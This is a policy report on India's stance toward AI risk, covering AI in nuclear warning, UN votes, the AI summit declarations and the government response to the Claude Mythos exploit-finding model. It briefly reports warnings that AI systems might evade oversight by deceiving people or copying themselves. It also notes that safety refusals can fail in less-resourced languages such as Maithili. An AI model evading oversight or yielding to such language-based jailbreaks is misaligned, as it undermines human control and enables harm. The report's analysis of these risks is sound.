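| A missile base in western China to Delhi | 2,000 km | 11 minutes |

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Radar operators need perhaps a minute to detect a launch and work out where the missile is going, and someone then has to reach India's Prime Minister. If the missile came from Islamabad, that might leave three or four minutes to decide what is happening. The obvious way to save time is to let software detect the launch, identify the missile and draft an initial response.

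Nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a very accurate warning system could be false. If a system never misses a real attack but gives one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of an attack in a given year is one in a thousand, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. Even if better AI cut false alarms to one a century, about 91 of every 100 alarms would still be false, and officers who had seen the system perform well for years would be more inclined to believe them. Engineers also have no recordings of real nuclear attacks to train the AI on, so they would have to use simulations and missile tests.

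On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which landed in Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. If an automated Pakistani system had reported a fast missile arriving from India, the report would have been accurate. But judging that a lone missile on a quiet evening was probably a mistake required time and knowledge of politics. The same accident would have been much harder to recognise as a mistake in the middle of a crisis like Operation Sindoor.

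India's nuclear doctrine removes some of the pressure to launch quickly. Since 2003 its stated policy has been not to use nuclear weapons first, and only the civilian political leadership can authorise retaliation, through the Nuclear Command Authority. A country that plans to absorb an attack before it answers doesn't need to launch within six minutes. Pakistan has made no such promise, however, and American officials believe China is developing the ability to launch on warning. A false alarm in Delhi could also do damage without leading to a nuclear launch. If the government responded by moving its missiles out of storage, Pakistani software monitoring for that movement could raise another alarm.

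### What India has said about AI in nuclear command

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) on 1 December 2025, according to Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026). NC3 includes the sensors that warn of an attack, the computers that assess it and the links that carry orders. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). In the resolution's first paragraph, the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over these systems until countries eliminate all nuclear weapons.

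India abstained in the First Committee and explained why in *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Nuclear Weapons Cluster* (Permanent Mission of India, 2025). It accepted that AI in nuclear command "raises questions" and said its position was that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". But it also said that the subject was complex, that governments did not agree on the concepts, that AI might improve nuclear command, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

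South Asia Monitor's *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* finds a good deal of common ground between India's position and the resolution, and reads the worry about stigma as that of a developing country that wants to use the technology. Both call for a human to make the final decision on use, but the Assembly also demanded human control over the rest of the system, which India did not promise. Software might show a prime minister a 92 per cent chance of an incoming attack, a recommendation for one of three responses and a countdown. If she approves the recommendation with a minute left, India has kept its word, but it is doubtful that she controlled anything. The Seoul blueprint, which India did not endorse, had addressed this gap by asking for human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions.

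Even so, nuclear command comes closer to passing the three-part test than anything else in India's public record on AI. In the same explanation of vote, under a different resolution, the diplomats spoke of the "serious threat to survival of humankind" from nuclear weapons. To guard against that outcome, India has a rule that people decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and a body with the authority to apply it. But the diplomats did not connect this threat with the questions about AI. The rule also dates from 2003, when it was meant to keep nuclear weapons under civilian control, and India has announced no limit on AI in warning systems.

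### Two readings of the refusals

Some observers read these votes as a repeat of India's refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which let five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else. On this reading, India rejects any limit that would keep it in second place, and it will avoid rules on military AI until it has caught up. Indian diplomats still defend the NPT refusal, and in October 2025 they told the First Committee that a treaty binds only the states that freely consent to it (Permanent Mission of India, *India’s Explanation of Vote (PRE-VOTING) NUCLEAR WEAPONS Cluster*, 2025).

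Others take India's explanations of vote at face value, as objections to the forum and the definitions. The record on autonomous weapons fits this reading better. India did not catch up with the United States or China in military AI between 2023 and 2025, yet it changed its vote from no to yes after the sponsors revised the text to send the work back to the CCW.

The CCW works by consensus, which gives India a veto, and a government that wanted to avoid limits would prefer it for that reason alone. Indian diplomats ask for consensus in other fields too. In November 2025 they voted for a resolution on verifying nuclear disarmament but called a separate vote on one paragraph because they wanted the resolution's expert group to work by consensus. India may be acting on a principle about how states should make rules, or out of a habit of keeping the power to block them. Its vote for a non-binding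 resolution is consistent with either motive.

India's record on landmines is a better guide to what it might accept. It has never joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated outside the CCW, and it abstains when the General Assembly endorses that treaty. Its diplomats cite the needs of countries with long borders and the lack of an effective alternative. But India accepted the CCW's rules on mines. It stopped making mines that detectors can't find, altered its existing ones and suspended exports. If it treats autonomous weapons the same way, it will agree to rules on design, testing and export, but refuse a ban on any weapon its army thinks it needs.

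Neither reading explains the abstention on nuclear command very well. The diplomats did complain about unsettled concepts, but they did not say the General Assembly was the wrong forum, and their remark that AI might improve nuclear command is a reason to keep open the option of using it. The comparison with the NPT doesn't fit either, because the resolution made the same demand of every nuclear power. The United States and Russia, which had the most to lose, voted against it (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). A simpler explanation is that countries with nuclear weapons don't like outsiders making rules about how they command those weapons.

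India's abstention was also mild by its own standards. In November 2026, India and Israel were the only countries to vote against a resolution on regional arms control that Pakistan and Belarus had proposed, which passed with 180 votes (The New Indian Express, *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control*, 2026). Indian diplomats are willing to be nearly alone in opposing a text they think would harm the country's security, but they did not treat human control of nuclear systems as a threat of that kind.

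The next two years in Geneva will test the two readings on autonomous weapons, because India now has the forum it asked for and a text on definitions. If India accepts binding limits that apply equally to all countries, including limits on weapons it is still developing, its objections to the forum and definitions were sincere. If it finds new faults in the definitions each time agreement is near, or softens only as its own weapons enter service, the first reading becomes much more likely. A treaty that banned new types of autonomous weapon but let countries keep those already in service would repeat what India disliked about the NPT, so India could reject it on either reading. The useful evidence would be whether India then offered to support an equal ban.

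## What India signed and said at the AI summits and the United Nations

India has stayed out of most agreements on military AI, but it has signed a statement at every civilian AI summit since the first, in November 2023, where it agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration from the February 2026 summit, which India hosted, did not contain the word "risk".

Declarations like these are weak evidence of what any one government believes. Diplomats bargain over each phrase, and a government may accept a sentence it doubts, or give up one it cares about, to get the others to sign. Speeches are better evidence because no other government edits them, though a prime minister talking to investors has reasons to sound optimistic.

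### Two declarations in 2023

Britain held the first summit, on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. India was one of 28 countries that, with the European Union, signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but also mentioned problems of control. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop tools for safety testing. The declaration passes the first two parts of the three-part test, although it gave nobody money or authority.

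The signatories also endorsed India's usual themes. They wanted to bridge the digital divide and help developing countries build AI capacity. They also favoured a "pro-innovation" approach that maximises the benefits of AI and takes its risks into account. G20 leaders, chaired by India, had agreed to almost the same wording for that approach in New Delhi two months earlier.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, spoke for India. He argued that governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation on social media, with toxic results, and shouldn't repeat the mistake with AI. Two years later, MeitY's committee adopted "Innovation over Restraint" as one of its principles.

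In December 2023 India hosted the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 28 countries and the EU. Its ministers listed concerns including misinformation, unemployment, unfairness and threats to personal data and democratic values, but they did not list catastrophe. Modi went further in his opening speech, saying AI could help destroy the 21st century as well as develop it, and warning that terrorists could get hold of AI weapons. He called for a global framework that included a protocol for testing and deploying high-risk and frontier AI tools.

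### Seoul and Paris

The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced the most detailed warning India has signed at any of these meetings. Leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a declaration without India, but India joined 26 other countries and the EU in a longer statement by ministers. The ministers warned that AI could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and that some systems might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They agreed to work on thresholds beyond which such capabilities would pose severe risks. Modi was campaigning in a general election and did not speak at Seoul.

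Sixteen AI companies also promised in Seoul to publish their own risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

Modi co-chaired France's AI Action Summit with President Emmanuel Macron in February 2025. About 60 countries signed the summit's statement, including India and China, while the United States and Britain refused. The signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety but added no new warning about catastrophe. They wrote mostly about access, market concentration, jobs and energy. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety.

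Modi mentioned the worry that machines might become more intelligent than people, and answered that only humans hold the key to humanity's future. He called for common standards to address risks, and said governance also had to include access for the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, because those countries most lack computing power, talent, data and money.

### The agenda in New Delhi

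The fourth summit, in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit. India organised it around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", each with an international working group:

- human capital
- inclusion for social empowerment
- safe and trusted AI
- science
- resilience, innovation and efficiency
- democratising AI resources
- economic growth and social good

Safety was therefore one of seven themes. Before the meeting, the Transformer article *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* predicted that such a broad agenda would produce few concrete results.

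People at the summit did talk about the larger dangers. Sam Altman of OpenAI said early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI could arrive within five years, according to Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*. Voice&Data's *India summit shifts AI safety concerns from ethics to law* describes a briefing at which Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect discussed present harms, such as misinformation, and the race towards AGI. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports a complaint by Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever" but left them out of the official outcome.

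### Who endorsed the declaration

The number of endorsers rose after the summit. On 21 February, the day the declaration came out, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsers. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) listed these as 86 countries and two international organisations. The list later published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

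The list includes the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran, but not Pakistan. Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from it.

### The wording beside Bletchley's

The word "risk" appears, in one form or another, 18 times in the Bletchley declaration and never in the New Delhi declaration. The New Delhi declaration also does not contain the words "safety", "harm" or "frontier", and it uses "voluntary" ten times.

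| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None named |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control" | None named |
| Areas of most concern | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation | None named |
| Need for research | Understanding "these potential risks" is "especially urgent" | Understanding "the potential security aspects remains important" |
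| Developers | "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety | "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Next step | Shared evidence, safety tests, risk-based policies | A voluntary library of tools, benchmarks and good practice |

The sentences on research are so alike that the drafters in New Delhi probably worked from the Bletchley text. Both begin with "deepening our understanding". The New Delhi version replaces "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important". The working group's title also changed, from "Safe and Trusted AI" to "Secure and Trusted AI" in the declaration's heading. Britain had made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

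The paragraph on security appears word for word in a draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), so delegates did not weaken it in last-minute bargaining at the summit. But the draft is marked "revised", and an earlier one may have contained more about risk. The draft also does not indicate which government asked for the wording.

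India did no better on access to computing power, its own main cause. Its most important proposal on this was a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, meant to widen access to basic AI resources. The signatories "take note" of the charter, which in diplomatic language means neither approving nor rejecting it, and call it voluntary and non-binding. Nolan pointed out that they did not mention how few countries and companies hold the computing power, though the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of it. Since India could not get firm language on access from this group, the weak language on safety is poor evidence that India did not care about safety.

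### What the companies promised

The Indian government also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists the companies involved as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, along with India's Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket.

IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* describes two voluntary promises by AI developers. The first is to publish anonymous, aggregated information about how people use their systems, so governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. The second is to test models better in languages and cultural settings that developers have neglected.

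Unlike the Seoul promises, neither commits a company to hold back a dangerous model. Perrigo found that neither overtly mentions the earlier summits' work on risk. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

The companies' promise to make their models more reliable and accessible in languages spoken in India could do more for safety than it seems to. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests mostly in English and a few other large languages, and the refusals can be less reliable elsewhere. A model might refuse to help with malicious software in English but agree when asked in Maithili. Testing whether it can answer a Maithili speaker's question about crop insurance wouldn't reveal that, so the companies would have to add harmful requests to their tests. India has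 the speakers to run such tests in dozens of languages.

### What Modi said in New Delhi

Modi's two speeches at the summit differ in tone. In the opening address, published by PMINDIA as *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he divided people into those who see fear in AI and those who see fortune in it, and said that "India does not see fear in AI."

He still said that AI could do damage. He compared it to nuclear power, which has both destroyed and helped, and said people should give AI "the open sky" but keep command in their own hands. He also compared it to GPS, which suggests a route but leaves the driver to choose. The GPS comparison fits a chatbot that gives advice, but it fits an AI agent running a company's network less well, because the agent makes decisions itself.

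His framework for AI is called MANAV, the Hindi word for human, and stands for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate systems. Sovereignty here means that data belongs to the people who generate it. The dangers he discussed at most length were deepfakes and harm to children. He wanted companies to label deepfakes the way food companies label ingredients. In an interview about the summit, published by PMINDIA, he said risks grow as more people adopt AI, and gave biases of gender, language and social background as examples.

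At the leaders' session, Modi brought up runaway AI by explaining the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which a machine told only to make paperclips uses up all the world's resources to do it (PMINDIA, *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit*). It makes the same point as the cancer example in Sanyal and colleagues' paper. Modi concluded that AI needs clear human values and that humans must always set its direction.

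India's Prime Minister has spoken explicitly of a catastrophe from AI in front of other leaders. He presented it as an ethical issue, but saying that AI needs human values restates the problem, because developers do not yet have a reliable way to give a model the values they intend. He made a more concrete suggestion that AI companies take a "glass-box" approach and make their safety rules visible and open to checking. Outsiders could then see which rules a company had set, but they would still need tests to find out whether the model follows them.

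Neither speech repeated his 2023 proposal for a protocol on testing frontier models or the warning about terrorists. He told the opening session that some countries and companies wanted to develop AI confidentially, as a strategic asset, while India believed in sharing it. He argued that millions of young people could make open code safer. That is true of ordinary bugs, but attackers can also use the code and its developer can't take it back, which is also the objection to Sanyal and colleagues' open licences.

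Modi promised to add 24,000 GPUs within six months to the 38,000 India already had, but the IndiaAI Mission's total had hardly changed by August.

### Did India move the summits away from safety?

BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit* called the change from "Safety" to "Impact" in the summit's title a policy position. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* described the summit's declaration as "a retreat from even modest collective ambition".

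India's defenders can reply that the retreat from safety began in other countries. The South Korean hosts had already dropped "safety" from the summit's title in 2024, and the American government argued against the whole subject in Paris the next year. Policymakers told Nolan that the New Delhi summit followed naturally from Paris, which had shifted the priorities from governance to commerce. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* also treats New Delhi as a continuation of Paris.

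This explains why the text changed in that direction, but not how much it changed. In Paris, India, as co-chair, signed a statement that still credited the Bletchley and Seoul summits with progress on safety. A year later, when India was in charge of the agenda, the summit statement did not include that acknowledgment.

The United States may account for some of the difference. It had refused to sign in Paris, and on 20 February the White House official Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The next day his government endorsed the declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) infers that Washington may accept cooperation as long as it is voluntary. India wanted as many signatures as possible, and a vague text would have been the easiest way to get the American one. In *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*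 (Takshashila Institution, 2026), Lokendra Sharma makes the general point that including many countries dilutes the language. He still thought it "a great sign" that the United States, China, the EU, Britain and Russia had all endorsed the same text.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that the wording of summit statements matters much. He told Perrigo that other governments have no leverage because companies build frontier systems almost entirely in the United States, with a little in China. But those same companies made specific safety promises at the Seoul summit, which had no power to compel them. India had most of their chief executives together and could have sought similar promises, but it asked for data on usage.

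A better defence is that access is itself a safety question for most countries. Modi made this argument at the G7, a group of rich democracies, on 17 June 2026, two months after Claude Mythos showed how well a model could find flaws in software. In the speech, which PMINDIA published, he said that no country is secure in cyberspace unless all are, and that democracies should therefore have access to frontier models to protect their critical infrastructure.

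If a new model found a serious flaw in software that runs power grids in forty countries, and only American companies could use the model, American utilities would repair their systems first. An Indian operator might learn of the flaw from an attacker. For that operator, being shut out of the model would be a danger in the same sense as the model's misuse.

But wider access also gives attackers more chances to get in, and Modi seems to have noticed. In February he called AI a global common good that everyone should share, but in June he asked for access for "democratic nations". Access also doesn't help much against loss of control, since an Indian company with the best American model would have as much trouble stopping it as an American company would. And the Bletchley signatories covered both access and catastrophe in one document, so caring about access is no reason to leave out catastrophe.

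India therefore followed others in this change and then, as host, presided over a text that took it further. Its motive could have been indifference, the wish for an American signature, or a belief that poorer countries had waited long enough for a summit about their own needs. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told Perrigo that no credible Western summit would have had the slogan "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and that she liked being able to talk seriously about welfare. The declaration doesn't show which motive mattered most. Twenty-six governments that had signed the warning at Bletchley also signed the New Delhi text, which omits it. One of them, Britain, kept testing frontier models for dangerous abilities between the two summits.

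At the G7, Modi also asked for more on safety than his own summit had produced. He wanted developers to build safety in from the start and governments to agree on common standards and testing frameworks, as they have for aircraft and ships. A new type of airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator certifies it, and no country has an equivalent rule for frontier AI. Modi did not say he wanted one, and he asked in the same sentence for regulatory sandboxes, which would loosen the rules.

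### The United Nations

The UN set up two bodies on AI in 2025, an annual Global Dialogue for governments and a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries. One of the experts is Balaraman Ravindran, who helped shape Indian policy as chair of the committee behind the Guidelines and now has a regular part in the UN's assessments of AI.

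The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and received the panel's annual report. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, led the Indian delegation. He named human oversight, human rights and preventing misuse as foundations for governing AI. According to *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026), he also said that poorer countries couldn't participate meaningfully until the world closed "the glaring capacity gaps", and that divisions between governments should not "allow technology to outrun diplomacy".

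Misuse and oversight are terms broad enough to cover catastrophe, but Singh did not name a specific one. He called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", though it can't bind anyone. In *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), DFRLab had hoped that Geneva would supply what the New Delhi declaration lacked, such as measurable indicators and a way to hold governments to their promises, but Singh's speech, as reported, again offered principles.

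He also called the UN the right place to reach consensus on AI. The declaration from the summit India had hosted five months earlier doesn't mention the UN, and Digital Watch had criticised the summit for sidelining the UN's work. American hostility to global governance may explain the omission, or India may prefer whichever forum gives it the most influence at the time, which in February was its own summit.

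In November 2026 India's ambassador to the UN, Harish Parvathaneni, told the Security Council that people must oversee AI in armed conflict. Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026) reported that he also recommended using AI tools and satellite images to help the UN anticipate crises.

### BRICS

In 2026 India chaired BRICS, a group started by Brazil, Russia, India and China and later joined by South Africa and other countries. The group's leaders had issued a separate statement on AI in 2025, under Brazil's chairmanship. They called for global governance that would "mitigate potential risks" and meet the needs of all countries, especially in the Global South, while respecting sovereignty and national rules.

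Under India's chairmanship, BRICS continued to emphasise development. At their May meeting in New Delhi, the foreign ministers spoke of AI's opportunities for growth and of cooperation to make it more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026). In September the leaders adopted a declaration that recognised "immense opportunities" from AI for growth and sustainable development, Zhang (2026) reports in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*.

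India can't easily use BRICS to discuss the dangers of frontier models in detail. China is the only member that builds models near the frontier, and India regards China as a military rival. Access and sovereignty are easier subjects, because every member can support them without revealing anything about its own systems.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control, which he wants to pursue when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists the compact's main elements as human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

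India does not appear to have responded publicly in the first week. It is too early to draw any conclusion from this, especially as Britain has not published a text for other governments to sign.

Much of the proposal matches earlier Indian statements. Modi has told two audiences that humans must stay in command of AI. The Guidelines call for a national database of AI incidents, and MeitY officials say a duty to report incidents already exists. Independent checks would be harder to agree on because the New Delhi signatories preferred "industry-led voluntary measures", but the Economic Survey and Modi's G7 speech both favoured more outside testing.

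The G20 should also suit India, which as a full member would help write the compact. The group works by consensus, so India could block a version it disliked, but so could the United States. In September 2026 the G20 agreed on principles for emerging technologies, but IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) describes their aims as faster innovation, investment and growth.

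The burden on India would be small at first. Independent checks on frontier models would apply mainly to American and Chinese companies, and Indian agencies would learn from them about failures they now read about in the press. India would most likely worry that other governments would use human control as a reason to deny it strong models or give it access months after everyone else. Britain could address that worry by promising that countries that accept the checks can use the tested models to defend their hospitals and power grids. Modi asked the G7 for roughly that bargain in June.

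## How the government responded to Claude Mythos and the agent incidents of 2026

When Modi asked the G7 for access to frontier models on 17 June 2026, India had just lost access to one. Five days earlier, the US government had barred foreign nationals from two new models made by the American company Anthropic. One of them, Mythos 5, was a newer version of a model whose skill at finding and exploiting software flaws had alarmed Indian officials since April.

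Officials responded to Mythos within weeks, treating it as a cyber threat. They took the loss of access as proof that India relied too heavily on foreign AI. They said very little in public about the risk of losing control of AI, even after that summer's incidents involving AI agents.

Part of this account comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. They may be right, but the government can drop a plan it has never announced without explaining why.

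| Date in 2026 | Event | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits access to about 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| 23 April | The Finance Minister warns banks about the threat | The state broadcaster |
| 26 April | CERT-In issues a high-severity advisory | CERT-In |
| 25 May | CERT-In publishes a longer blueprint for defence | CERT-In |
| Early June | A few Indian organisations get access to Mythos | Unnamed officials |
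| 12 June | The US bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to India, but Mythos 5 does not | Anthropic and press reports |
| 3 July | The IT Secretary says it is probably time for a separate AI law | The IT Secretary |
| 3 July | The press reports a plan for an AI command centre | Unnamed officials |
| 8 October | The IT minister promises a consultation paper within a month | The minister |
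| 6 December | The paper is late, and MeitY cites developments in advanced models | MeitY, through Hindustan Times |

### What Mythos could do

Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for public release. It let selected organisations, most of them American, use the model through Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in their own software. ThePrint's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) noted that India was not on the list.

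MP-IDSA's *The Making of a Mythos*, a brief from the Defence Ministry's think tank, describes the results that caused the alarm. Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found 271 flaws in the Firefox browser with no guidance after the first instruction. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 in a similar exercise and needed human guidance. The scan that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but it was part of a run that cost $20,000.

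Mythos could also write working attacks for the flaws it found. Writing an attack used to take time, which defenders used to make repairs. Suppose a bank learns of a flaw on Monday and needs until Thursday to test and install the fix. The bank is safe if criminals take two weeks to build an attack, but it is exposed for three days if a model builds one in an hour.

Indian institutions are often slow to patch software. Microsoft had patched the Windows flaw two months before the WannaCry ransomware attack exploited it, but many Indian computers still lacked the patch. MP-IDSA adds that Indian banks have built layers of their own software on top of central systems that are hard to change, so a flaw deep in this software could take a long time to remove. It warns that a model like Mythos might report so many serious flaws that Indian security teams could not handle them all.

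The brief also argues that Mythos was less unusual than the alarm suggested. The flaws already existed, and Britain's AI Security Institute found comparable skills in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two independent laboratories got similar, though less exact, results from cheaper public models. That should worry India more, because criminals could have much the same ability without access to Mythos.

### The first warnings

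Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman and IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw met the heads of India's banks on 23 April. News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026) reported that Sitharaman called the threat unprecedented. She told banks to hire the best security specialists they could find and report suspicious activity immediately. She also asked the Indian Banks' Association to set up a joint system for responding to attacks, and wanted banks and CERT-In to share threat intelligence in real time. "We need something new," she said after the meeting, according to Outlook Business.

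The Reserve Bank was already checking whether the financial sector was secure, according to Rediff's *Indian Banks Discuss AI Security Risks After Global Concerns* (2026). A panel under C.S. Setty, chairman of the State Bank of India, began to assess the risks from Mythos and how to reduce them.

CERT-In's advisory followed three days later. Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026) reported that it warned frontier models could find flaws, write attacks and run multi-stage operations with little human help. The advisory was not an order, but the law firm Khaitan & Co's *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026) told clients that preparing for AI incidents was increasingly a baseline by which others might judge them. A bank that ignored the warning and then lost its customers' money would find that decision hard to defend.

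In May CERT-In turned the warning into detailed advice. Its *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) covers measures from staff training to backups and sets target times for dealing with flaws.

| Type of flaw | Target |
|---|---|
| Attackers already use it, and it affects vital systems exposed to the internet | 12 hours, where feasible |
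| Critical, and reachable from outside | 1 day |
| Attackers already use it, but it affects internal systems | 1 day, unless other documented protections are in place |
| Critical, in valuable internal systems | 3 days |
| High severity | 5 days |

The first target is about 120 times shorter than the two months in which many organisations failed to install the WannaCry fix. Rushing can also do harm. For example, a hospital that installs an untested update overnight can crash its patient records. CERT-In therefore lets organisations contain a flaw in other ways, such as by disconnecting the affected system. The times are only indicative, and a small hospital with two IT staff will probably miss most of them. Still, CERT-In based its advice on how fast attackers could now move, which shows that it understood what had changed.

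### Access gained and lost

India wanted to use Mythos as well as defend against it. The government was in talks with both Anthropic and the US administration by late April. According to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns*, it did not want to favour some companies over others, so it asked for access on behalf of critical infrastructure and left private firms to request it themselves.

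In May the government reportedly also asked Anthropic to host its models in India. According to Business Today (2026), the reasons were national security, data protection and uncertainty over whose law would apply to sensitive information. Checking the code of India's payment network with a model hosted abroad would mean sending that code to foreign servers, which officials had good reason to avoid.

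By late May, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were using an older Claude model to look for flaws in their own software, according to unnamed officials cited in a report carried by ThePrint. Infosys makes Finacle, a program that many banks run on. According to the same report, CERT-In was testing government login systems and Aadhaar, the national identity programme.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Senior officials said the next day that fewer than ten were Indian and that these worked in cyber security, telecoms, banking and finance, according to Myind's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026), which retells an Economic Times report. The officials would not name the organisations. They said CERT-In, for which the government had specifically requested access,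 might be among the public bodies to get a preview.

The access lasted at most ten days. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had just launched. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same day. ORF America's *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation* noted that India had been among the first countries to receive wider access to Mythos, and that the block raised concerns about American reliability and about dependency on AI.

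Hosting the models in India would not have prevented this, because the order depended on the user's nationality and not on where the servers were.

### The American assurance

S. Krishnan, the civil servant who heads MeitY, usually called the IT Secretary, took the matter to Washington. On 24 June he met Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica. According to The Tribune's *US says in talks with India on Anthropic Fable model rollout*, Krishnan said India had asked how America could be a reliable supplier, since "we can't have abrupt cutoffs".

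He believed he had been promised continued access. Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* quotes him as saying that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". Helberg was more cautious in public, speaking of a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models and saying the discussions were too sensitive to describe.

The assurance therefore rests on Krishnan's account of a private meeting, and he gave that account less than two weeks after Washington cut off a technology it had allowed India to use. Even if the Americans meant it, a promise not to withdraw technology would not give India access to Mythos 5, the model it most wanted and was still waiting to receive.

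The US relaxed its controls at the end of June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), which gave Indian advocates of sovereign AI a strong argument. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported that Fable 5 became available in India again on 1 July, but that only the original Glasswing participants could use Mythos 5. That apparently excluded the Indian organisations added in June.

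Officials quickly concluded that India should depend less on foreign AI. By 15 June the government had asked NITI Aayog to find gaps in India's AI strategy and suggest ways to become self-reliant, Free Press Journal reported, citing the Economic Times. On 13 July, at the launch of a report on digital threats, Krishnan said India had "no other option but to build domestic capacity" in AI, according to The Pioneer's *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats* (2026). He had earlier proposed a less demanding remedy in Washington, at least three or four trusted sources for each technology.

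India can realistically find three or four suppliers for magnets or ordinary chips, but there may be only two or three for a model as capable as Mythos, most of them subject to the same American export law. Building an Indian equivalent would take years, if it is possible at all on the IndiaAI Mission's budget. India has therefore kept asking for access to American models while trying to reduce its dependence on them.

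Some companies considered a quicker way to protect themselves. Gupta reports that Indian businesses were looking at GLM-5.2 and Qwen, Chinese models they can download and run on their own machines. No government can switch off a downloaded model, but a bank that chose one would rely on Chinese developers instead and might still need new versions from them.

### CERT-In's war room

While the talks went on, CERT-In set up a closed testing environment that officials call a "war room". Staff there use other AI models to find flaws in software, fix them and practise the steps they would follow with Mythos. Krishnan called it a "dry run", according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). He also urged government departments to spend at least 15 per cent of their IT budgets on cyber security.

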